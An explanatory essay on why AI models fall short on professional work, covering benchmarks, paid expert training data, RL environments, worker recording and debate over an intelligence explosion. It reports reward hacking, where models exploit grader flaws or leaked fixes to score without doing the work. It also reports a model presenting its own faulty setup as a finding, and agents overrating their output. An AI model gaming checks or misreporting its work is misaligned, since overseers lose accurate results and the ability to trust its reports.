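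Epoch AI's researchers tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the marking guides. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard for employees.

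The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. They suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

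The best scores on several recent tests of professional work can't simply be ranked against each other, because the tests measure different things. AA-Briefcase consists of long office projects, while Agents' Last Exam and GDPx cover a range of professional fields.

| Test | Best score | Model | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
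| Epoch's own tasks | 65% | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | Average share of marking-guide items met |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% | Claude Fable 5 | Tasks on which the model met every criterion |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | 0% | All tested, including Fable 5 | Tasks completed |
| GDPx | 19.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Overall score, with all-or-nothing marking in law and finance |

An all-or-nothing standard can make a fairly capable model look almost useless. If a task has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 84% of the time, it will meet all 20 only about 3% of the time (0.84^20 ≈ 0.03). That model might still save an employee a good deal of work if its mistakes don't take too long to find and fix.

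The Berkeley researchers quoted in The College Fix's *Far from human-level* say the hardest tasks on Agents' Last Exam require long reasoning, deep expertise and reliable execution. A score of zero can't show which of the three the models lacked.

Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

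### Engineering and design

The Remote Labor Index includes product design, architecture and other computer-aided design (CAD) work, and its evaluators include subject experts. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still judged it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded.

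Another client supplied a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements, and asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. Newer models drew more accurate plans, but none of Fable 5's three showcased projects would have been accepted as finished work.

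Earlier agents made similar mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues describe floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches and a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. The sketches were in the input files, and anyone who compared the drawings carefully would have noticed the mismatches, so these errors have little to do with an architect's unrecorded judgement.

Evaluators in the index examine files on a screen, so they can't tell whether a bracket would crack in use. A physical product is a stricter test. The three electronic devices that Fable 5.2 designed before its release all worked, which is good evidence against the idea that engineering as a whole is beyond models. But electronics is one of the better-recorded parts of engineering, since manufacturers publish detailed data sheets for components. OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra include a car transmission,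 but the demonstrations are meant to show how well the model uses a computer, and a transmission can look right on a screen and still wear out early.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. The firm made the benchmark's 206 tasks with 14 specialised data suppliers. When it launched GDPx on 1 November 2026, the best model scored 12%. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 reached 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

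Those low scores are weak evidence that models lack engineering knowledge. The overall figure also covers law, finance and software, and SemiAnalysis deliberately chose very hard tasks. Safety filters also stopped the two leading models from attempting some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, which lowered their totals.

### Physical skill

Robots learn many tasks from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. Black and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0 (2024) on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or roughly five years of full-time work. Teaching it a particular task took another 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. It learned to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which most adults can do after being shown a few times.

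Robots appear at first to have come further than the missing-data argument predicts. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can do much of the work in driving and warehouses, but little in nursing and general repair, even in highly controlled surroundings.

Controlled settings reduce the need for skill, as Autor expected. Anthropic finds that either robots or language models could do about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack, and both kinds leave few usable records.

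Robots have improved slowly. Each year for the past 50 years, they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the amount of work they still can't do would halve in about 34 years (0.98^34 ≈ 0.5).

AI could break this trend. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test of handling objects with two robot arms, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a simulation can leave out much of the friction and variation of real objects. The result is still notable because Fable is a general-purpose model that wasn't built for robots.

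Robots are rare in most workplaces more because of their price than because of missing knowledge. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

### How a model passed on the habits of the best support agents

The clearest evidence against a strong version of the missing-data argument comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023, revised 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company, some of whom began using an AI assistant that suggested replies during text conversations with customers.

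1. The company already had records of past conversations and of how well each agent performed.
2. Developers trained a language model on these conversations, marking which ones came from the best agents.
3. The model picked up patterns that went with good results, such as how to calm an annoyed customer or which question would identify the fault.
4. It suggested replies based on those patterns to every agent with access, who could use or ignore them.

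Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners and less skilled agents gained the most, around 30%, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' who worked without it.

The pattern of gains suggests that the model passed on what good agents already knew. Less skilled agents began to write more like the best ones, and agents who had used the assistant stayed more productive during outages. The best agents didn't need to explain their methods, and might not have been able to.

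The study shows that a model can learn unstated knowledge from a good record. But the agents' whole job was conversation, so the transcripts contained almost everything the best agents did to help a customer, and the company knew which conversations had gone well. An engineer who rejects a design after a minute's thought leaves no comparable record. The important question about any job is therefore how much of the skill its records capture.

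### Other reasons why models fail

One rival explanation is that models are weak where nobody can score their work reliably, since reinforcement learning needs a grader. Mathematics and programming have both good records and good automatic checks, so success in those fields doesn't show which matters more. Work that has only one of the two is more useful evidence.

| | A program can check success | People must judge success |
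|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the work | Mathematics and code: very strong | Logos, sound effects and reports: often good enough |
| Few examples of the work | Unfamiliar puzzle games: strong | Planning experiments and redesigning a room: weak |

Even the early agents on the Remote Labor Index matched professionals on some logos, sound effects and written reports. Models can therefore do well without an automatic check when many finished examples exist. The puzzle games are from ARC-AGI-3, in which a player must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, although results depend on the test set-up. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. So a clear score can make up for a lack of examples, at least in small artificial worlds, and models struggle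 most when they have neither a clear score nor examples.

Good graders are hard to build for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help to track progress. But training a model to score well with this judge might make its work look better without correcting errors such as misshapen bathrooms in its pictures.

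Missing context is another possible cause. A new employee can ask what a client prefers or look up how a colleague handled a similar case, while a model often has only the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by shortening GDPval's instructions, for instance leaving out where to find the relevant data, and GPT-5 did worse. This suggests that supplying context helps, but not that it can close the whole gap with professionals.

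Other results suggest that it often can't. In AA-Briefcase, the company Artificial Analysis gives models thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files, but Fable 5 fully solved only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. No model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. However, the test doesn't compare the same tasks with and without the files, and finding the right message among thousands is itself difficult.

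Epoch's design task gives a simpler example. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it still produced a chart cluttered with information. An Epoch designer's version was clean and simple. This fits the missing-data argument, because a finished chart shows what the designer kept but not what they removed. But the designer could also have learned the style from finished charts. If so, the model's problem is that it learns too little from examples.

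People also pick up context by doing a job repeatedly. Epoch tested whether models do this by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, again and again. Bogaart and colleagues reported that by July 2026 Epoch had seen little evidence that the models learned from experience. A model with that weakness would lag behind an experienced employee even if its training data covered everything the employee knew on their first day.

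Unreliability accounts for many of the remaining failures. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, and some were both. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. Missing expertise is a more plausible cause of the poor quality found in 45.6% of submissions. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when that meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game.

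Checking helps, as one would expect if unreliability is the main problem. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when a second agent inspected the files and had the first revise them. The second agent worked from the same brief and added no new record of expert practice, so the models could fix at least some of the failures without one.

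On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, whereas on METR's programming tasks, models fail more often as tasks get longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and trying out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. They must be weak in some particular abilities, because simple carelessness would cause more failures on longer projects, which usually offer more chances to make a mistake. The weakness could as easily be in hearing, sight or the use of software as in expert knowledge.

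Missing records are therefore probably one cause among several, and they matter most where the work is also hard to score automatically. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose rapidly, which suggests that much of the early shortfall came from problems developers could fix without experts' unrecorded knowledge. Failures of judgement, such as the cluttered chart and the misread experiment, are harder to attribute to such problems. To measure how much missing records contribute, a researcher could train two copies of a model, include recordings of experts at work in only one copy's training data, and have professionals judge how both perform on new tasks.

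## Can developers buy or record what experts know?

AI developers spend billions of dollars a year on outside training data, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Part of the money pays lawyers, bankers and other professionals to demonstrate their work or to set and mark tasks for models. Developers and their suppliers have also begun to record office staff and factory workers on the job. Both approaches can fill gaps in the records, but covering each skill is expensive, and some knowledge doesn't show up in any recording.

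### The market for expertise

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment company and switched to training data after AI developers kept asking it to find experts. In November, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. Foody puts the company's network at more than five million experts, but only about 30,000 work in a given week, according to Mercor figures cited in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the people who do this work.

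Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In Project Mercury, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Those examples record how an analyst builds a spreadsheet, which a collection of finished spreadsheets doesn't show.

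Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models, according to reporting by The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Sacra, which tracks private companies, says this revenue includes the experts' pay. Roughly two-thirds goes to the experts, so they received about $410 million in those six months.

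Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* puts the experts' pay at over $4 million a day. That averages about $930 a week for each of 30,000 people, or nine hours' work at $100 an hour. So most experts probably contribute part-time, alongside another job or between jobs.

### From a skill to training material

Suppose a developer wants a model to design brackets as well as an experienced engineer does. The engineer can contribute in three ways.

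The simplest way to record what an expert knows is a demonstration. An engineer designs a bracket and explains each choice while software logs the steps. Training on this record makes a model more likely to take similar steps in similar cases. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry for a January 2026 Epoch AI article, and heard that demonstrations work best where good examples are easy to produce but attempts are hard to grade. A demonstration can include the shapes the engineer rejected, but it can include the reasons only if the engineer is aware of them.

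The engineer can also write a marking guide, or rubric. It might require the bracket to carry twice the expected load, leave room for a spanner and have no sharp corner near the weld. A person or another model then uses the guide to score the model's designs. Marking guides matter most in fields with no objective test of quality. 凤凰网 describes a copywriter who joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. A guide can include only the standards its writer can put into words, and the Remote Labor Index abandoned marking guides for this reason.

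The most elaborate product is an RL environment. Barber and Denain's account and Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) suggest roughly the following process.

1. Software engineers build the practice setting, such as a copy of a design program.
2. An expert turns a piece of realistic work into a task, with instructions and the necessary files.
3. The expert writes a solution and decides how to score attempts. A program may check the result, or a model may apply a marking guide.
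4. A second expert may try the task without seeing the solution, to confirm that it is possible.
5. A model attempts the task many times, and the builders fix any flaw that lets it score well without doing the work.
6. The developer adds the task to a training run.

An environment can teach a model a skill that the expert can't explain. If a simulator shows where a bracket cracks, the model can find shapes that don't crack, even though the engineer has only a hunch about the weld. But the grader has to measure the right thing, so the simulator's designers must already know how welds fail.

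### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

RL works by comparing attempts, so a task that the model always fails or always solves teaches it nothing.

A pass-or-fail grader scores each success 1 and each failure 0. If a share p of attempts at a task succeed, the average score is p, so each success is 1 − p above average and each failure is p below it. The average squared difference is p(1 − p), a simple measure of how much there is to learn from the attempts. It is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, about 0.03 when 3% do, and zero when none or all do.

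Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task in at least 2–3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, which is why a second expert should try it. One interviewee suggested including some tasks the model can't do yet, since they can become useful later in training, and dropping tasks once the model passes them about 70% of the time.

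A task is therefore useful for training only while its difficulty suits the model's ability. As models improve, developers have to keep buying harder tasks, which fewer people are qualified to write.

### Why graders get gamed

Training rewards any attempt that scores well, including one that exploits a flaw in the grader (called reward hacking). For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the answer online, or find the corrected code in a later version that the task's builders left in the project's files.

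A model that cheats only occasionally can still learn mostly to cheat. If it solves a task honestly in 5% of its attempts and cheats successfully in 10%, two-thirds of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. That share grows as the model cheats more often. Models can also exploit marking guides. If a guide gives a point for mentioning the risks of an investment, a model can earn it with a generic paragraph that shows no judgement.

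Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the most important sign of a good environment was resistance to gaming, which took many rounds of testing to achieve. They also named quality control as the main bottleneck. Finding experts was easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they hadn't used a language model to write it. Some suppliers sold hastily made copies of websites that were too buggy to be useful.

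For rarer skills, experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading developers, told Transformer that few people in the world are good enough at attacking AI systems to help train models to resist such attacks. Higher pay solves this shortage only slowly, because new specialists take years to train.

### What it would cost to cover the economy

Barber and Denain report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 for complex software work. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that training on a task also takes about $2,400 of compute.

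A million tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, and the compute to train on them would cost another $2.4 billion. The total of $3.4 billion is about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If the full $1,000 for each task went to experts paid $100 an hour, the tasks would take ten million hours, or a year's work for about 5,000 people.

Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, so a million tasks would give each about 1,250. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train one version of its model, according to Kourabi and Patel. That many tasks for every occupation would total almost 20 million and cost $67 billion. Many occupations share tasks, such as writing reports, so the total might be lower. But DeepSeek's tasks came from public code, and tasks in unusual trades would cost much more to make.

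Compute costs more than the average task, so buying cheaper tasks can cost more overall. Suppose half of the tasks sold at $500 are usable, compared with 90% of those sold at $1,500. With $2,400 of compute added to each task, a usable task costs $5,800 from the cheaper supplier ($2,900 / 0.5) and about $4,300 from the more expensive one ($3,900 / 0.9). This argument favors Mechanize, which competes on quality, but it applies whenever compute costs are similar.

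### Recording people at work

Developers who record ordinary work don't need to invent tasks. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would collect 300 years of experience within four months. Covering 800 occupations would take 800,000 people. Forethought expects this much data to be enough only for future AI that learns as efficiently as people do.

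In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, because its models needed examples of how people use computers. The chief technology officer told an employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). After more than 1,500 people signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). It then suspended the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, in June because sensitive recordings had become visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project*, 2026). Reports conflict on whether Meta trained any model on the data.

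A screen recording shows the order in which someone opens files, tries a formula and undoes it. If an engineer studies a drawing for ten minutes and then deletes a part, the recording shows the pause and the deletion but not the reason for either. Asking people to narrate their work would capture some of the reasons, but it would also slow them down.

Developers also record manual work with cameras. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai collected over a million hours of first-person video in one month and wants ten million by March 2027. A million hours is 100 times the robot data that Physical Intelligence used for π0. An hour of this video is less useful than an hour of robot data, because developers must still work out how a robot with a different body could make the same movements. Customers ask for wrist cameras too, because a head camera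 may miss the moment when a hand touches an object.

Neither camera measures how hard the hand presses. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) gives an example from Objectways, an Indian company that sells such recordings. A robot that learned to grip the steel plates common in Indian homes could smash an American family's ceramic ones. Objectways also has people do jobs while holding robot claws, so that a robot could copy the recorded movements. In a textile factory in the same city, a woman who earns $90 a month packing aprons told NPR that nobody had explained why she had to wear a camera.

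Companies may already hold better records of past decisions than any camera could collect. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code. A project's history is easy to turn into RL tasks. Builders restore the code to its state before a programmer fixed a bug, have a model attempt the fix, and check the result with the programmer's own tests. But only 21,336 of 450,000 changes to public projects, about 5%, became tasks in the SWE-rebench benchmark.

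An engineering company's archive would be harder to convert, because few old drawings come with an automatic test. Its earlier drafts, failed tests and email arguments could still be valuable. A contractor's files from past jobs hold smaller amounts of the same kinds of evidence, but they often belong to a former employer or client.

| Source of data | What it can catch | What it usually misses |
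|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | Steps, rejected options and reasons the expert can explain | Reasons the expert isn't aware of |
| Marking guides | Standards the expert can put into words | Quality that experts recognise but can't define |
| RL environments | Skills with results that a grader can check | Anything the grader doesn't measure |
| Screen recordings | How people use software, including corrections | Thoughts, and conversations away from the screen |
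| Head and wrist cameras | Movements and the order of manual steps | Force, balance and touch |
| Company archives and old files | Earlier versions, failures and written disagreements | Decisions that nobody wrote down |

In Collins's terms, demonstrations and archives are good sources of relational knowledge, which people could state but haven't. Cameras record part of somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, and sensors on tools or gloves could record some of the force an expert applies. The collective knowledge of one workplace is spread over many people, so recording a single expert will miss much of it.

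Raw recordings may also be too disorderly for current training methods, according to Transformer. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. He expects that developers would first need months of this data, that their first attempt would fail, and that learning to use the data would take longer still. Customer-support transcripts worked well in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study partly because the company knew which conversations had succeeded, but most recordings of work don't include a label showing whether the work succeeded.

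### Why companies may refuse to share

The companies with the most useful archives have a good reason to keep them private. If a manufacturer's methods go into a general model, its competitors can use them too. AI companies know this, and promise business customers never to train on their data.

Forethought expects many companies to share their methods eventually, for two reasons. The first is that an AI developer could pay a company more than its expected future profits, because a model that learns the company's methods could create more value across the economy than the company could earn. Forethought accepts that today's models create too little extra value for such deals, so this reason applies mainly to much more capable AI.

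Second, a contract can protect the secret. The developer trains a separate copy of a model on the company's data, for that company's use only. The company keeps its advantage, but learning is slower than if many companies pooled their data, and the general model does not improve. An AI could then have a rare skill that nearly everyone is unable to use.

Exclusive deals also depend on trust. A company may doubt that the developer will keep its promise or protect the data. Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack on the supplier in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Employees may resist training their replacements, and privacy law may delay the use of customers' data. Forethought expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, because once one company in an industry adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard to hold out.

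Bargaining could fail even if everyone would gain from a deal. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry with three companies, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp, which each earn $1 a year. The table shows what happens when they sell their knowledge to an AI company.

| Companies that sell | Industry profit | Share of those that sell | Share of each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | – | $1 |
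| Two | $5 | $1 between them | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $9 between them | – |

When two companies sell, the third has the only knowledge that is still scarce and earns $4. The two sellers get an average of 50 cents each, less than they earned before, so no pair wants to sell. If all three sell, they share $9, but each could get $4 by refusing to sell. Keeping all three in the deal would therefore take at least $12, which is more than the industry earns.

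A contract that takes effect only if all three sign would solve the problem. A company that refused would cancel the deal and get $1 instead of an equal share worth $3, so each would have a reason to sign. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes a related remedy, in which the people and organisations that produce information pool their data and bargain through representatives they trust.

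Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is. It depends on each company knowing something the others don't, as makers of bread, butter and cheese would. If the companies were three bakeries with similar methods, an AI company would need to buy from only one of them, and the other two could lose their advantage without being paid. Holding out is therefore most likely to work for companies with rare expertise, which public data is also least likely to cover.

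### Does buying expertise count as scaling?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building knowledge of a subject into their programs, but programs that relied on more computation eventually did better. Econlib gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and surpassed programs that used human strategy.

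Rogers (2026) objects in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that language models are a poor example of this lesson. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to write the text a language model learns from. Developers stopped writing rules about language and used the knowledge in billions of documents instead, so scaling increased their dependence on human knowledge. Sutton said in 2025 that whether language models fit the lesson was an open question, since they use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge.

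The trade in expert data supports Rogers's objection and resembles the work of turning specialists' answers into rules for the expert systems of the 1970s. Rogers similarly compares choosing training data to suit particular benchmarks to building those systems. This approach covers common cases well but misses many rare ones, and nobody knows which. The comparison is limited because a model that practises on a thousand tasks can improve on similar ones, while a rule covers only the cases it describes.

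In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) go further and call experts' tacit knowledge the current bottleneck to AI progress. They argue that teaching a model a whole job takes full-time specialists who design environments over months, and that contractors working a few hours at a time can't do it. All three work at Mechanize, so they stand to profit if developers agree. Foody has a similar interest in claiming that AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it, and many of Barber and Denain's interviewees also sell environments.

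Developers' spending is better evidence, because they have no reason to exaggerate the value of what they buy. It shows that they value expertise highly, and Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) adds that they would hardly build in skills one by one if they expected models to learn them on the job. But the spending doesn't show that expertise is the scarcest input. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion a year on environments, while projections put OpenAI's research compute at about $19 billion for 2026. That comparison leaves out the staff and compute that developers use to make their own data. And if quality falls when suppliers expand quickly, spending will stay low even if developers want much more.

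Expert data is also getting more expensive to scale relative to compute, because computation keeps getting cheaper and an hour of a lawyer's time doesn't. Developers can offset part of this cost by reusing tasks for later models and having models draft marking guides.

Buying expertise counts as scaling only if scaling means spending more on whatever training requires. It involves more than adding compute and existing records, because someone first has to notice which skill is missing, find a person who has it and work out how to grade it.

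## Can models learn unrecorded skills through practice, simulation and deployment?

People learn many unrecorded skills by trial and error. Models could do the same in simulations or at work with real customers. Two essays from 2026 disagree about how much models could learn by practising inside a data centre. Tom Reed argued in May that models will learn most jobs only by doing them in the economy. Forethought argued in September that AI systems could first invent a much better way of learning and then learn most jobs within about a year.

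### Reed's case for deployment

Reed argues against a popular forecast in which AI systems take over AI research, improve themselves rapidly and soon surpass people at everything. The argument has five steps.

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that includes models.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
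4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fill the gap.
5. The missing data will therefore come only from using models throughout the economy.

Reed supports the first step by pointing out how uneven models are. They could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Companies also fix weaknesses one at a time. At Mechanize, an engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct a single failure seen in a leading model. If skill spread easily from one task to another, there would be little reason to pay for this work.

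For the second and third steps, Reed asks how well models would write code if the internet had never existed. Reed guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human work to make up for its absence. Even at $20 an hour, ten billion hours would cost $200 billion. Reed thinks most occupations are in this position now, and compares training on text about a job to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

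The chess comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, because it could play against itself and use the rules to determine who had won. A model therefore doesn't need records of a skill if it can practise and find out whether it succeeded, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth step.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation would fail. The first is that AI systems inside a data centre couldn't tell whether they were improving. If Claude 8 were trying to make Claude 9 better at running restaurants, it could write a test of restaurant management, but Claude 9 could learn to pass the test without learning to run a restaurant. Reed's essay is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As evidence, Reed cites METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half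 of the AI-written patches that pass automatic tests.

The second reason, which comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, is that nobody has a list of what customers will want, because people reveal their preferences only when they choose. Even a perfectly intelligent simulator couldn't include information that doesn't exist yet. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. Reed plans for weeks, but the plan fails in the first few minutes because the other players do something unexpected.

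This second reason applies to work that depends on other people's reactions, such as selling or designing products, but not to predicting whether a weld will crack, which depends on physics. Reed also makes exceptions for programming and for some marketing and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer. A company might also build factories and record the workers, but Reed expects that to be slow and expensive too.

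David Hugh-Jones made a similar case in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025). He stresses that we know little about how tacit skill carries over between jobs, even from town planning in Leeds to town planning in Bristol. People spend years specialising, so an AI that reasons as well as a person might still have to learn each job separately.

### Forethought's reply

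Forethought agrees that today's models would need far too much data to learn every job, but replies that learning methods transfer to new fields much better than trained networks do. Besides AlphaZero, it cites the Transformer, which researchers designed for text but which also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

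AI researchers would have an advantage over evolution, because they could look for transfer deliberately:

1. They develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics.
2. They test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a baffling government IT system, and on a few real-world tasks.
3. They keep changing the method until it works on all of them.

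Reed doubts that researchers could judge a learning method without a varied set of real problems. Forethought's plan partly addresses this doubt, since digital tasks are already very varied. But nearly all of them give quick feedback, and a method that does well on them might still fail at work whose results take two years to appear.

Forethought's examples also don't fully support its argument. AlphaZero played millions of practice games to master each game, and a Transformer needs a large training set for each new kind of data. These methods are general but inefficient. Only the human brain is both general and efficient, which shows that such a method can exist but not how hard it is to find. Forethought is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever match people. It also suggests making more synthetic data from each real example, finding a new kind of network, or extending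 what models can learn from the prompt. The last would probably require models to store ideas in a richer form than words.

With such a method, gathering the data would be fairly quick. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people would provide 300 years of experience in four months, which is about right (1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333). An emergency that an engineer meets once in ten years would appear about 33 times in the recordings. However, each recording would cover only four months of a career, so if the results of a decision took two years to emerge, no recording would contain both the decision and its results. Forethought accepts that highly specific roles would take longer, because a model would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

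### Would missing data stop progress from accelerating?

Forethought concedes that two data problems would slow an intelligence explosion. One is that once AI systems surpassed the best people, they would have to produce better data than any person could provide. They could do this by having a model work on a problem for a long time, then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly, but that would take more compute and effort than copying an expert.

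The other is the "paradigm tax", the effort of learning new techniques that have no literature. AI systems could avoid it by sticking to familiar techniques, but they would then miss some of the best new ones. The tax would disappear once models could master an idea from a few documents, which Forethought expects only late in the explosion.

Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If missing data made everything take 50% longer, the two steps would take six months and one and a half months. The second step would still take a quarter as long as the first.

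This holds as long as the handicap stays the same. Suppose each step would take r times as long as the one before if the handicap were constant, but the handicap grows by a factor g at each step. Each step then takes r × g times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r × g is below 1. The table extends Forethought's example to a third step and adds a case with gentler acceleration.

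| Months for each step | No handicap | Constant handicap of 1.5 | Handicap of 1.5 that grows by 1.5 each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step takes a quarter as long (r = 0.25) | 4, 1, 0.25 | 6, 1.5, 0.4 | 6, 2.3, 0.8 |
| Each step takes four-fifths as long (r = 0.8) | 4, 3.2, 2.6 | 6, 4.8, 3.8 | 6, 7.2, 8.6 |

Forethought's conclusion therefore holds if the acceleration would otherwise be steep, but a growing handicap could cancel a gentle acceleration. Forethought expects the handicap to stay constant because every new technique starts without a literature, and every level above the human one lacks human examples. But new techniques also build on one another, so a research system might have to learn an increasing amount of unfamiliar material at each step. AI-written explanations would also accumulate, and nobody knows whether they would do so faster than the unfamiliar material. Forethought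 would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

A more serious objection, from a reader of the essay, is that AI may need to learn as efficiently as people before progress can accelerate at all, because choosing good research directions in a fast-changing field means developing judgement from few examples. If so, the explosion would depend on the learning method it is supposed to produce. Forethought answers that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data while AI did the rest. That could work for a time, but the people would increasingly limit the pace of research, and a shortage of compute for experiments might too.

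### Does practice at one task help with others?

Experiments on reinforcement learning (RL) show how far practice carries over to tasks outside the training set. They mostly test trained networks, so they can't show whether skills learned by a future method would transfer. They are more relevant to the period before any intelligence explosion, because Forethought accepts that developers may have to construct data for most parts of AI research if RL keeps generalising poorly.

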